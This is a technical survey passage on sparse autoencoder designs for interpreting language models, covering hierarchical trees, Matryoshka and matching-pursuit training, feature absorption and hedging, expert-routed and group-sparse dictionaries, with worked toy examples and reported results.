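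Reversing the order so that the contract latent is the parent doesn't help, because the French latent then can't activate on French recipes. The two concepts overlap, but neither is a special case of the other.

The tree can represent every combination by putting a copy of the contract latent under each language, all with the same atom $v$. With 10 languages and 20 kinds of text, a flat dictionary needs 30 latents, one for each language and each kind of text. A tree with languages at the top needs 10 parents with 20 children each, or 210 latents. Someone who wants to detect or suppress all contracts has to find all ten copies.

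Duplication also makes each copy rarer. If one token in 10,000 comes from a contract and 5% of the text on every subject is French, the French copy of the contract latent is active on one token in 200,000. That is too rare for it to have children in Tree SAE, even if a single contract latent would have qualified easily.

Training can avoid this problem in two less wasteful ways. It can place both concepts at the top level, where latents combine freely, but then the tree doesn't organise them. It can also activate the French latent weakly on English contracts, like the poetry latent under the run rule, but this uses up one of the limited places.

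Flat SAEs also duplicate concepts across languages, such as by having separate latents for a French full stop and an English one. To test for this, Muchane and colleagues had a language model translate 1,000 English passages into French, Spanish and German, then compared the eight strongest latents on the last token of each version. English and French shared about 3.8 of the eight in the hierarchical SAE and 3.1 in the flat SAE. Every other language pair also shared more in the hierarchical SAE, so a tree doesn't have to increase duplication overall. However, sub-latents are often only weakly active, so the eight strongest latents are probably mostly parents. The test may therefore miss the copies that a tree forces, which would be among the sub-latents.

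The problem of exclusive siblings is easier to fix. In *Digging Deeper*, Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) adapted the hierarchical SAE for image models and let each parent keep several sub-latents instead of one. In their dataset of kitchen pictures, the parents stand for ingredients and the sub-latents for varieties, so a code that keeps both a red-apple and a green-apple latent can describe a kitchen that contains both. Their wider model also allows a sub-concept that can be present only when its parent is absent, the opposite of a normal gate. But each concept still has only one parent, so the limit on cross-cutting concepts remains.

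### Do language models store concepts as trees?

The main argument for building trees into dictionaries is that language models seem to organise some concepts this way themselves. Park, Choe, Jiang and Veitch (2024) made this case in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, and Park and Veitch later worked on the hierarchical SAE. They studied unembeddings, the vectors a model uses to score each possible next token, using concepts from WordNet, a database that records which nouns are kinds of which others. They found that the vector for a specific concept is roughly the vector for the general one plus a perpendicular refinement. If "dog" were $(2, 0)$ and "corgi" were $(2, 1)$, the refinement would be $(0, 1)$, which is perpendicular to "dog". A dictionary can reproduce this arrangement with a parent atom for the general concept and a child atom for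 the refinement.

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, confirmed the pattern in Gemma 2B, where the refinements were close to perpendicular to the true parents but not to randomly assigned ones. They then constructed vectors by assuming only that words appear near each other more often the closer they are in WordNet, and found nearly the same pattern. A model could therefore acquire this geometry from word statistics, without any mechanism that treats "corgi" as a kind of "dog".

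The origin of the geometry matters for the gate, though it may not matter to someone who only wants good atoms. In Nava and Wyart's data, co-occurrence declines gradually with distance, whereas a gate is all or nothing. Some WordNet concepts also have several parents, so Nava and Wyart produced a tree by keeping a single parent for each word and leaving out ambiguous words. Their results therefore don't show how a model represents a concept that belongs under two others.

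SAEs also usually decompose activations rather than unembeddings. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) studied intermediate layers of four Llama and Qwen models, using places, people, organisations, organisms and research topics. They fitted linear maps from the representation of a child, such as Tokyo, to that of its parent, Japan, and tested them on held-out parts of the hierarchy. On Llama 3.1 8B, the maps identified the right parent 75% of the time. Changing the activation along the directions they found made the model favour a chosen wrong parent 56% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random directions.

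The interventions are better evidence that a model uses the hierarchy, and their success varied a lot. For organisms in Qwen3 14B, the maps found the right parent in 80% of cases, but the interventions worked in only 12%. For research topics, they worked in less than 20% of cases in every model. The maps' predictions at different levels of the hierarchy also sometimes conflicted. On Llama 3.1 8B, the maps correctly placed "dolphin" among the cetaceans but then put it under fish instead of mammals. The error could be in the maps or in the model's representation. If it is in the model's representation, a dictionary with a hard gate from mammals to cetaceans would either hide the cetacean feature or show a mammal feature that the model hadn't represented.

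Everything in Sakata and colleagues' data also has exactly one parent. Their people include athletes and scientists, but nobody who counts as both.

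## Hierarchy imposed through training instead of architecture

A gated tree gives every latent exactly one parent, which is a problem when a concept belongs under two. Two other methods put general and specific concepts into one dictionary without assigning parents. Matryoshka SAEs change the training loss, and matching-pursuit SAEs change how the encoder chooses latents. Both methods penalize some supports or make them unlikely, but neither forbids any.

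### Nested prefixes

In a Matryoshka SAE, named after the Russian nesting dolls, the latents stand in a fixed order. Several prefixes of the list must each reconstruct the activation without help from the latents that come later. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, add up the squared errors of all the prefixes:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \|x - \hat{x}_{1:m}\|^2,$$

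where $\hat{x}_{1:m}$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents. Their largest dictionary for Gemma 2 2B had prefixes of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents. One of the first 2,048 latents helps with all five reconstructions, while one of the last 34,816 helps only with the fifth.

The SAE is otherwise flat, so any combination of latents can be active for a French contract, $3u + 2v$. If the French and contract latents are both in the innermost prefix, no prefix has any error. If the contract latent is in the last group, the four smaller prefixes each miss it, which adds $4 \times 4 = 16$ to the loss. If the French latent is also in the last group, the loss rises by another $4 \times 9 = 36$. The loss therefore penalizes each latent for being in a later group, in proportion to its squared strength, but with perpendicular atoms it adds no penalty for any particular pair.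 The contract latent can be active with French or English equally well, whereas a gated tree would need copies of it to allow both.

### The arithmetic of absorption

The prefixes matter most when one concept implies another. Let $u$ again be "starts with S" and $v$ be "short". Suppose that of every 100 activations, 20 are $u$ alone, 5 are $u + v$ and the rest are zero. A faithful dictionary has the atoms $u$ and $v$. An absorbing dictionary has $u$ and $(u+v)/\sqrt{2}$, and its first latent is inactive on "short". Suppose also that the loss includes a penalty of 0.1 for each active latent, and that the inner prefix contains only the first latent.

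| Per 100 activations | Faithful | Absorbing |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of active latents | 30 × 0.1 = 3.0 | 25 × 0.1 = 2.5 |
| Error of the full dictionary | 0 | 0 |
| Total for a flat SAE | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Error of the inner prefix | 5 × 1 = 5 | 5 × 2 = 10 |
| Total with the prefix | 8.0 | 12.5 |

The flat loss favors absorption at any positive penalty per latent. With the prefix, absorption adds error, because on "short" the inner prefix has no active latents and misses $u$ as well as $v$. Absorption would reduce the loss only if the penalty per latent exceeded 1, and then the penalty for the "short" latent would exceed the error it removes. *HiPACE* (2026) derives the same threshold for using a child latent, assuming that the first atom points along the parent concept.

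This protection depends on a prefix boundary between the parent and the child. If both latents are in the same group, every prefix contains both or neither, so the comparison between the two dictionaries is the same as in a flat SAE. The last group in the Gemma dictionary holds 53% of the latents, and nothing in the loss discourages absorption among them. Latents for general concepts too rare to appear in an early group may therefore still have gaps.

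### Results for Matryoshka SAEs

Bussmann and colleagues first tested the Matryoshka SAE on a synthetic tree of 20 features in 20 dimensions, similar to the toy model in which Chanin and colleagues had demonstrated absorption. A standard SAE again showed absorption, while the Matryoshka SAE's atoms matched the true features almost exactly.

The next experiment used a four-layer language model trained on simple children's stories. A flat SAE with 300 latents had one for female words, including "she", "girl" and names. In a flat SAE with 1,000 latents, the female-word latent no longer fired on "Lily" or "Sue", because each name had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had latents for specific names and also a general female-word latent that still fired on those names.

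On Gemma 2 2B, with 40 latents active on average, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05 on the first-letter test, compared with 0.49 for a flat SAE with the same activation rule. The flat SAE spread each letter over about three latents, while the Matryoshka SAE used only one. The Matryoshka SAE was also better at removing one concept without disturbing others. However, it explained 70% of the variance, down from 72% for the flat SAE, and took about 50% longer to train. Bussmann and colleagues also found no clear advantage for Matryoshka SAEs on small models that play chess and Othello.

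The first-letter result is strong, but the test suits the method because there are only 26 letters, they are common, and their latents fit easily into an innermost prefix of 2,048, with the individual words in later groups. The result provides little evidence about a parent and child that are both rare. Using three prefixes gave more absorption than five, while ten gave slightly less than five but noticeably worse reconstruction, as one would expect if the boundaries between prefixes matter.

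### Choosing latents one at a time

*From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa et al., 2025) leaves the loss unchanged and replaces the encoder with matching pursuit. Like orthogonal matching pursuit, this method chooses latents one at a time based on the residual, the part of the activation still unexplained, but it doesn't readjust the strengths of earlier choices. Each step chooses the latent whose dictionary atom has the largest dot product with the residual and uses that dot product as the latent's strength.

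The flat toy dictionary from the start shows how matching pursuit differs from TopK. Its atoms included $a_1 = (1,0,0)$, $a_3 = (0,0,1)$ and $a_4 = (0.6, 0, 0.8)$ ($a_2$ plays no part here), and its encoder could never activate latents 1 and 3 together when $K = 2$. Let the activation be $a_1 + 4a_3 = (1, 0, 4)$. Latents 1, 3 and 4 score 1, 4 and 3.8, so TopK keeps 3 and 4. Matching pursuit takes latent 3 first, which leaves $(1, 0, 0)$. Latent 1 now scores 1 and latent 4 only 0.6, so matching pursuit takes latent 1 next and reconstructs the activation exactly.

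A bad first choice affects later choices in the same way. On $(1, 0, 2)$, latent 4 scores highest at 2.2 and leaves a residual of $(-0.32, 0, 0.24)$. Latent 3 then removes part of this residual, and the squared error is 0.10, compared with 3.2 for TopK. But the support is still $\{3,4\}$, although $\{1,3\}$ would reconstruct the input exactly. Matching pursuit selects $\{1,3\}$ only if latent 1 is more than twice as strong as latent 3, or latent 3 is more than three times as strong as latent 1.

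After each step the residual is perpendicular to the atom just chosen, so a second atom pointing in nearly the same direction scores close to zero. This makes overlapping atoms less likely to be active together, but no less likely to be in the dictionary. Costa and colleagues found that atoms in their trained SAEs overlapped more than atoms in flat ones, but the atoms active on the same input overlapped less.

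Rescoring all the latents at each of 50 steps takes about 50 times as many multiplications as a flat encoder needs, unless the encoder stores all the overlaps between atoms in advance.

### How well matching pursuit recovers a hierarchy

Costa and colleagues tested their matching pursuit SAE on a tree of 20 concepts, with 11 at the top level, three of which had three children each. Flat SAEs showed absorption. The Matryoshka SAE avoided it only in some runs, and even then gave siblings atoms that pointed partly away from each other. The matching pursuit SAE recovered every atom and every strength when sibling directions were perpendicular or mildly correlated (0.3). At a correlation of 0.6 it recovered only part of the structure, and at 0.9 all the methods did poorly.

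Two aspects of this test favored matching pursuit. The other SAEs had to meet a target of 1.36 active latents on average, whereas matching pursuit could continue until almost nothing was left to explain. It therefore faced no penalty for using separate latents for parent and child, so absorption offered no advantage. The Matryoshka SAE also trained for only 15,000 steps, compared with 40,000 in Bussmann and colleagues' own experiment, which may explain some of the failed runs.

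The tree also had no more concepts than dimensions, so it had no superposition. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) compares SAEs on larger synthetic data that combines superposition, correlation and hierarchy. On this data, Matryoshka SAEs had the best latents and matching pursuit had the best reconstruction. Matching pursuit explained more variance as superposition increased, which suggests it was fitting the interference between concepts. A residual-based encoder can always find another atom that reduces the error slightly, whether or not the atom's concept is present.

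Evidence for matching pursuit in language models is limited. Costa and colleagues trained SAEs with 100 active latents on a small language model trained on children's stories. Matching pursuit kept improving when they allowed more active latents than in training, while TopK got much worse. This property is useful when the right number of latents is unknown, but the experiment didn't include a Matryoshka SAE or test for absorption.

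### Tying the encoder to the decoder

Absorption requires the encoder and decoder to differ. The "starts with S" latent can stay off on "short" if its encoder vector is $u - v$, which scores 1 on $u$ and 0 on $u + v$, while its atom remains $u$. A tied SAE uses the same vector for both, so a latent with the atom $u$ must also score 1 on "short". *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*, a blog post, reports that tying the weights eliminates absorption in small synthetic examples.

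The same researchers then trained tied SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and still found something like absorption. Their follow-up, *Broken Latents*, traces the problem to the number of latents. With eight latents for four independent features, an untied SAE created a latent for the combination of two of them, while a tied SAE learned the four features and its spare latents died. Tying also worked with spare latents when some features implied others.

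The tied SAE failed when it had fewer latents than features and the features were correlated. With 20 independent features and five latents, it cleanly learned the five features that contributed most to the squared error. The researchers then chose two of these five and made a weaker feature appear whenever either one did. The latent for each of the two took in part of the weaker feature and a negative part of the other feature in the pair, probably because this avoids counting the weaker feature twice when both are active.

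Even a single latent trained on a parent feature with two children didn't learn a clean parent. Its atom mixed all three features, with or without tied weights. This is a problem for Matryoshka SAEs, because an inner prefix is a narrow SAE whose latents are supposed to learn the parents. *Broken Latents* suggests that the mixing would be milder if the parent mostly appeared without any given child.

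### Feature hedging

*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) introduced the term "hedging" for this mixing. It occurs when an SAE has a latent for one concept but no room for a correlated one. The latent can then reduce the reconstruction error by including some of the missing concept.

The "short" example shows how much. Tilt the single atom of the inner prefix by an angle $\theta$ from $u$ towards $v$, and let its strength be the dot product with the activation. The squared length that it accounts for in 100 activations is

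$$20\cos^2\theta + 5(\cos\theta + \sin\theta)^2,$$

out of a total of 30. At $\theta = 0$ this is 25, which leaves the error of 5 in the table. The maximum is about 26.2, at $\theta \approx 13°$, which leaves only 3.8. The best single atom therefore contains about 0.24 as much "short" as "starts with S". Chanin and colleagues trained a one-latent SAE on data with exactly these frequencies and measured a ratio of about a quarter.

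In a Matryoshka SAE, the full reconstruction loss limits the atom's tilt, because the tilted latent adds an error of $20\sin^2\theta$ to the full reconstruction if it is on for words other than "short". Minimising both errors together gives a tilt of 7° and lowers the total in the table from 8.0 to 7.4. So the prefix loss prevents absorption, but the faithful dictionary still doesn't have the lowest total error. The first latent responds about 12% more strongly to "short" than to other S-words, and using its atom to steer the model towards S-words also steers it slightly towards "short".

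Hedging would also explain the siblings that pointed away from each other in Costa and colleagues' test. If the parent's atom contains a little of every child, each child's atom has to subtract the other children.

Absorption gets worse as an SAE gets wider, while hedging gets worse as it gets narrower. Hedging can also occur without a hierarchy between concepts. A latent that represents one concept mixes in a positive component of any concept that tends to appear with it, and a negative component of any concept that tends not to. A stronger sparsity penalty can prevent the positive mixing when the correlation is mild, but it can't prevent the negative mixing, because a negative component doesn't make the latent fire more often. In the toy examples without a strict hierarchy, adding a second latent eliminated hedging.

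Chanin and colleagues measured hedging in language models by adding 64 latents to trained SAEs, continuing training with and without them, and checking how far the old atoms had moved along the directions of the new ones. They subtracted the movement expected along random directions. Hedging was far higher in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but was still present at 65,536. In one case, a new latent for stylesheets in web pages took the largest component from an existing latent for "rel", the HTML attribute that links to them.

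The innermost prefix of Bussmann and colleagues' Gemma dictionary has 2,048 latents, which is in the range where hedging was high. The errors may also spread because every later reconstruction includes the early latents, as *SAE++* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds. Bussmann and colleagues tried preventing later groups from influencing earlier ones during training. When few latents were active, this reduced absorption further, but it made probing and reconstruction worse. That fits the calculation above, in which the full dictionary's influence reduces the tilt from 13° to 7°.

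Chanin and colleagues instead give the inner prefixes less weight. In the "short" example, a weight of 0.25 reduces the tilt to about 3°, and with a penalty of 0.1 per latent, absorption still doesn't lower the total loss. For Gemma 2 2B, they used prefixes from 128 to 32,768 latents and multiplied the weight by 0.75 at each step inwards, so the innermost prefix counted for about a third as much as the full dictionary. This improved most scores and kept absorption low. Heavier inner weights did better on one test of removing spurious correlations, and Chanin and colleagues couldn't explain why. Bussmann and colleagues had also tried lighter inner weights, but they saw worse results on that test and on absorption, so they kept the weights equal.

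No single weight suits every concept. In a toy model whose three children appeared with 2%, 20% and 50% of their parent's occurrences, the best single weight still left some absorption of the rarest child and some hedging of the most common one.

### Gemma Scope 2

The largest public use of Matryoshka training so far is Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2, a set of SAEs for the Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. According to the release announcement, the technique helps the SAEs detect more useful concepts and fixes certain flaws in the previous release.

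The technical report supports much less than that. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) confirms that its SAEs used Matryoshka training, but doesn't compare SAEs trained with and without it. The only effect it reports is that early latents fire more often than later ones, though not in strict order of frequency. The loss should produce this pattern whether or not the early latents are free of hedging, because leaving a frequent concept out of the inner prefixes raises the loss more than leaving out a rare one. McDougall and colleagues list whether Matryoshka SAEs help with feature splitting among the open problems they hope others will study.

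## Latents divided into blocks: expert routing and group sparsity

Latents from different groups of a Matryoshka SAE can be active together in any combination. Switch SAEs and group-sparse dictionaries use blocks of latents to restrict co-activation. A Switch SAE uses only one block for each activation, so latents in different blocks are never active together. A group-sparse dictionary can use several blocks at once, but all the latents in a block switch on and off together.

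### One expert per activation

Mudide, Engels and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders*, introduced the Switch SAE to make the encoder cheaper. Its router gives each of the $N$ experts, which are small TopK SAEs, a probability based on the activation, and only the most probable expert, $i$, encodes the activation:

$$\hat{x} = p_i(x)\, E_i(x - b) + b.$$

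Multiplying the expert's output by its probability $p_i$ lets training adjust the router. An extra loss term encourages the router to send each expert about the same number of activations.

Since the encoder scores only one expert's latents, it needs about $N$ times fewer multiplications than a flat encoder for the same number of latents. In return, most pairs of latents become inexpressible. With $F$ latents in equal experts, the forbidden share of pairs is

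$$\frac{F - F/N}{F - 1} \approx 1 - \frac{1}{N},$$

which is 87.5% for eight experts and 99.2% for 128. Product keys restrict a similar share of pairs, but they allow a pair if a crossing latent is active too. In a Switch SAE, no extra latent makes the pair possible. If the French latent is in one expert and the contract latent in another, a French contract, $3u + 2v$, loses at least the weaker concept, however large $K$ is.

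Training can avoid this loss by putting a copy of the French latent in the contract latent's expert. A concept that combines with everything needs a copy in every expert. In a dictionary of 24,576 latents, copying 100 such concepts takes 700 extra latents with eight experts and 12,700 with 128, which is more than half of the dictionary. Balancing the load across experts also forces some copying. If each of eight experts receives an eighth of the activations, a concept present in 30% of them needs latents in at least three experts.

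### Copies and reconstruction

Mudide and colleagues expected such copies, because concepts don't divide into clusters that never occur together. They trained Switch SAEs with 24,576 latents on layer 8 of GPT-2 small and counted the atoms whose cosine similarity to their nearest neighbour was above 0.9. Between 5% and 10% of the atoms had a near-duplicate by this measure, compared with none in a flat TopK SAE. This count probably misses looser copies, because each copy learns only from the activations that its expert receives. For example, a French latent in an expert for legal text could drift towards legal French.

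As in a gated tree, anyone searching for a duplicated concept has to find all its copies. With expert routing, a copy may also be inactive only because the router chose another expert. Mudide and colleagues warn that copies could complicate steering and circuit tracing, but they didn't test either.

At equal compute, Switch SAEs were clearly better than flat ones. A Switch SAE with eight experts of 24,576 latents each needs about as much compute per activation as a flat SAE with 24,576 latents in total, and it had a lower error across the sparsity levels tested. Switch SAEs often reached the same error as flat SAEs with about a tenth of the compute. With the same number of latents, however, they reconstructed worse. Explained variance with eight experts and $K = 64$ was:

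| Activations | Flat TopK SAE | Switch SAE |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 8, residual stream | 0.989 | 0.987 |
| GPT-2, layer 8, attention output | 0.846 | 0.803 |
| GPT-2, layer 8, feed-forward output | 0.782 | 0.733 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12, residual stream | 0.961 | 0.955 |

The residual stream is the running total to which every layer adds its output. Mudide and colleagues conclude that Switch SAEs lose very little there, but the differences are small partly because the flat SAE leaves little variance unexplained. In all four rows, the Switch SAE leaves roughly 15% to 28% more variance unexplained than the flat one. GPT-2's performance does support their conclusion. Replacing layer 8's residual stream with its reconstruction reduced performance by 0.7% with the Switch SAE and 0.6% with the flat one. For attention outputs, the losses were 15% and 6%.

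Switch SAEs did especially well when few latents were active. This is consistent with forbidden combinations causing part of the loss, since a small set of active latents contains few pairs. Mudide and colleagues suggest that the latents that matter most for an activation may tend to belong to the same cluster.

### Activating several experts

*Beyond Redundancy* (Xu, Tan et al., 2025) lets the router choose $e$ experts and applies a single TopK to all their latents. With $e = 2$, any pair of latents can now be active together, provided the router chooses the experts that contain them. Three latents in three different experts still cannot be active together, and with 64 experts, about 95% of all triples are of this kind.

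Xu and colleagues trained these Scale SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, again with 24,576 latents. Each version scored 768 latents per activation by activating two of 64 experts, four of 128 or eight of 256. With 32 to 128 active latents, their reconstruction error was 37% to 43% lower than that of the best alternative with equal compute. But with equal compute, the flat SAEs had only 768 latents, no more than the activation has dimensions, so the comparison doesn't show how much the remaining exclusions increase the error relative to a flat dictionary of 24,576 latents. Scale SAEs also amplify the differences between encoder vectors within an expert, so the gain doesn't come from the routing alone.

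With one active expert, the error was high and training was unstable. Two experts reduced the error sharply, and more than two added little. Near-duplicate atoms were also much rarer with two or more. One would expect this if forbidden pairs are the main problem, but the instability with one expert probably exaggerates the benefit of adding a second. Xu and colleagues' Switch SAE did no better than a flat SAE at equal compute, whereas Mudide and colleagues had found a clear advantage.

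A test on 1,500 past-tense verbs suggests why the copies disappear. The verbs were spread across many experts when only one expert was active at a time, but a few experts handled most of them when several were active. A single active expert has to cover everything about a verb, including the topic of the text, so verbs from different topics may go to different experts, each with its own past-tense latent. When two are active, one can specialise in verb forms while the other covers the topic.

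### Concepts that need more than one direction

Group-sparse dictionaries address a different problem, which is that some concepts don't fit on a single direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) showed that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent days of the week and months of the year as circles. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles for calendar arithmetic, such as adding days to a weekday. Locating a point on a circle around the origin takes two coordinates, so a concept like "month" needs a plane.

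Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, calculate how many atoms a flat dictionary needs for such a concept. Suppose the concept fills a $d$-dimensional subspace, its activations have length $t$, and at most $k$ atoms can be active for it, with $k$ less than $d$. To keep every error below $\varepsilon$, the number of atoms $N$ must satisfy

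$$N \ge C \left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k},$$

where $C$ doesn't depend on $\varepsilon$.

A rough count explains the exponent. There are about $N^k$ ways to choose $k$ atoms. Each choice spans a $k$-dimensional subspace and reconstructs any activation within $\varepsilon$ of that subspace well enough. An activation can differ from the subspace in $d - k$ perpendicular directions, so each choice covers a share of the concept proportional to $(\varepsilon/t)^{d-k}$. Covering the whole concept therefore requires $N^k$ to be at least about $(t/\varepsilon)^{d-k}$.

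For a circle with one active latent, $d = 2$ and $k = 1$, so the exponent is 1 and ten times the precision requires ten times as many atoms. With $N$ evenly spaced atoms and non-negative strengths, an activation of length $t$ is at most an angle of $\pi/N$ from the nearest atom, so the largest error is $t \sin(\pi/N)$. Keeping the error below 10% of the length requires 32 atoms, and below 1% requires 315. But if two latents can be active, three atoms spaced 120 degrees apart reconstruct every point exactly.

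The theorem is less relevant to months than it first seems, partly because it assumes that the concept fills at least a patch of its subspace. If the months were twelve fixed points, twelve latents would reconstruct them perfectly, and many readers would find a latent for each month easier to use than a circle. Also, $k$ is the number of latents available for this one concept, so a dictionary with $K = 50$ can easily use two for months.

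In a separate result, Dalili and Mahdavi prove that adding atoms lowers the L1 penalty even when the dictionary already has enough. As in absorption, one combined atom incurs a lower penalty than two separate ones. The proof doesn't cover TopK.

Their experiment with TopK supports the theorem's central claim that a tight budget causes splitting. Each artificial activation combined four concepts, which had up to 16 dimensions. When $K$ fell from 64 to 32, the number of atoms that the SAE used for a 16-dimensional concept rose from 32 to 647, and explained variance within the concept's subspace fell from 93% to 47%. The SAE still used about eight atoms for each four-dimensional concept. The pattern was less clear in real language models, where *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* found several redundant latents active at each point of a curve, only some of them specific to one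 stretch of it.

### Subspace-Aware SAEs

In the Subspace-Aware SAE (SASA), Dalili and Mahdavi divide the latents into groups of equal size. The encoder computes a score for every latent, treats each group's scores as a vector and keeps the $s$ groups with the longest vectors. Every latent in those groups keeps its score, even if it is negative. Suppose two groups have the scores $(3, -4)$ and $(4.5, 0)$, and $s = 1$. The encoder keeps the first group because its vector has length 5 and the second has length 4.5, even though the second group contains the largest single score.

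A group for months could represent January as $(1, 0)$, April as $(0, 1)$ and July as $(-1, 0)$. All three vectors have length 1. The length indicates that the text mentions a month, and the coordinates indicate which month.

Latents in different groups can be active in any combination, up to the limit $s$. In a dictionary of 24,576 latents with groups of six, each latent is tied only to the five others in its group. A Switch SAE of the same size with eight experts prevents each latent from being active together with 21,504 others.

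Not every concept needs all the dimensions of a group, so the loss includes a penalty on rank:

$$\lambda \sum_g \|D_g E_g\|_*.$$

The matrix $D_g E_g$ maps an activation to the group's part of the reconstruction. The penalty is the sum of this matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix uses each direction. On artificial data with groups of ten, the penalty lowered the effective number of dimensions from 7.1 to 4.2 for one-dimensional concepts, and from 8.1 to 7.9 for eight-dimensional ones. The reduction was much larger for the one-dimensional concepts, but still left them well above one dimension.

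### Results on GPT-2 and Mistral-7B

On GPT-2, Dalili and Mahdavi compared SASA with TopK SAEs, Matryoshka SAEs and BatchTopK SAEs, which apply the sparsity limit to a whole batch instead of each token. Each had 24,576 latents, with about 120 active. SASA's latents were divided into 4,096 groups of six, with 20 groups active.

| Measure | SASA | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model performance kept | 98.7% | 99.7% |
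| First-letter absorption | 11.3% | 21.7% |
| Absorption in ten concept families | 23.9% | 46.4% |
| Accuracy at predicting the family member | 86.2% | 68.9% |
| Interpretability score | 83.2% | 88.4% |

The concept families include weekdays, colours and countries. Dalili and Mahdavi tested whether a unit that detects weekdays also encodes which weekday it is. They trained a classifier on either one SASA group or up to six flat latents.

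SASA's reconstructions lost 1.3% of GPT-2's performance, which looks small but is about four times as much as the best alternative lost. The first-letter result depends on the number of active latents. With 60 instead of 120, BatchTopK had slightly less absorption than SASA. SASA's advantage on concept families was more consistent, but part of it comes from scoring a whole group as one unit and each flat latent separately. A group has six directions to cover all the weekdays, so it is less likely to miss one. Allowing 24 latents instead of six narrowed SASA's lead in predicting family members to 94.8% against 86.7%.

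The Mistral-7B comparison used an existing SAE with an L1 penalty. SASA had less first-letter absorption (25.9% against 66.1%) and kept slightly more of the model's performance. This is weaker evidence for grouping because SASA also had half as many latents, with about 80 active instead of 285, and trained on half as much text.

The month example comes from this model, where Dalili and Mahdavi found 77 latents in the flat SAE and eight SASA groups that responded to month names. The 12 most important latents contributed 28% of the flat SAE's total activity on those names, while the two most important groups contributed 67% of SASA's. In the leading group, the average positions of the months form a ring in calendar order.

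They also tested whether the model uses what the group represents. The prompts stated a month and then repeated the sentence up to the point where the month should come. Removing the group's directions from the activation at the first mention lowered the probability of naming any month from 86% to 41%. In other prompts, adding a vector from the group raised that probability from 6% to 79%, while the control vectors raised it to 8% at most. The directions clearly affect the output, but they don't hold all the information, since the model still often named a month without them. Other groups, or the rest of the sentence, may supply what is missing.

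### Block-sparse featurizers for images

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, applied the same idea to vision models and called the result a block-sparse featurizer. They built three versions. The first is close to SASA without the rank penalty. The second makes the atoms within a block perpendicular and reuses them as the encoder. The third replaces the fixed number of active blocks with a penalty on their lengths.

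Dictionaries can be compared by how many bits it takes to describe an activation to a given accuracy. Specifying which $s$ of $G$ blocks are active takes $\log_2 \binom{G}{s}$ bits. For the SASA dictionary on GPT-2 this is about 179 bits, while specifying any 120 of 24,576 flat latents takes about 1,089. The group structure shortens the description by ruling out some sets of active latents, which helps only if the remaining sets fit the data. They did on DINOv3, an image model, where descriptions were shortest with blocks of two to four dimensions. Even blocks with 16 dimensions used only about three on average.

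Fel and colleagues conclude that concepts in DINOv3 typically have two to four dimensions. But their measure can't distinguish one three-dimensional concept from three one-dimensional concepts of similar strength that share a block.

Their clearest example of a concept that a flat dictionary splits comes from InceptionV1, an older image model in which individual neurons detect curves at particular orientations. Flat SAE latents also each cover a narrow range of angles, whereas a single block covered all orientations as one closed loop. The loop has only one degree of freedom, the angle, but 89% of its variance was spread over three planes, or six dimensions, so a simple concept may need a fairly wide block. A flat dictionary doesn't necessarily need vast numbers of atoms for such a concept, because the larger exponents in the covering theorem apply to concepts that fill their subspace. For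 a loop, the number of atoms grows only in proportion to the precision, however many dimensions the loop bends through.

Fel and colleagues suspect that block sparsity would be a poor match for language if applied directly. SASA lost reconstruction quality on GPT-2, which is consistent with that suspicion, but it still represented some families of words better than the flat dictionaries did.

### What a group gives up

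Flat latents have separate readings, but the coordinates inside a group don't. Rotating the atoms of a group and its coordinates together leaves both the reconstruction and the group's length unchanged, so nothing in the reconstruction error favours one set of axes. Suppose French ($u$) and "contract" ($v$) share a group whose atoms are $(u+v)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(u-v)/\sqrt{2}$. The coordinates are then:

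| Text | Activation | Coordinates | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| French recipe | $3u$ | (2.12, 2.12) | 3.00 |
| English contract | $2v$ | (1.41, −1.41) | 2.00 |
| French contract | $3u + 2v$ | (3.54, 0.71) | 3.61 |

Both coordinates are active for all three texts, and neither stands for French or for contracts. Someone who knows $u$ and $v$ can still compute each strength exactly, but anyone else sees only one group that is active on three sorts of text. Fel and colleagues recommend using the directions along which a group's contributions vary most as axes. That works well for a smooth quantity such as lighting, but the direction of greatest variation may not match any single concept. Dalili and Mahdavi say their own interpretations often rely on manual inspection.

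Groups are also inefficient for representing simple concepts. A one-dimensional concept takes up all six latents in its SASA group, so a limit of 120 active latents allows only 20 active groups. A flat dictionary with the same limit can easily represent an activation made up of 30 unrelated one-dimensional concepts, but in SASA some of them would have to share a group or be left out.

Choosing a group size involves a trade-off. A smaller GPT-2 dictionary with 30 active latents can use five groups of six or 15 groups of two. The smaller groups kept more of GPT-2's performance (96.8% against 95.8%) and reduced the absorption of first letters from 14.9% to 7.7%, but they raised absorption in the concept families from 7.9% to 19.3%. First letters need only one direction each, while a family such as the weekdays benefits from several.

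### Why flat dictionaries split and grouped ones merge

A flat dictionary limits the number of active latents, and each latent has one direction, so the dictionary can use fewer active latents by splitting a multidimensional concept into pieces. A grouped dictionary limits the number of active groups instead, so it can represent another concept without activating another group if that concept fits into one that is already active.

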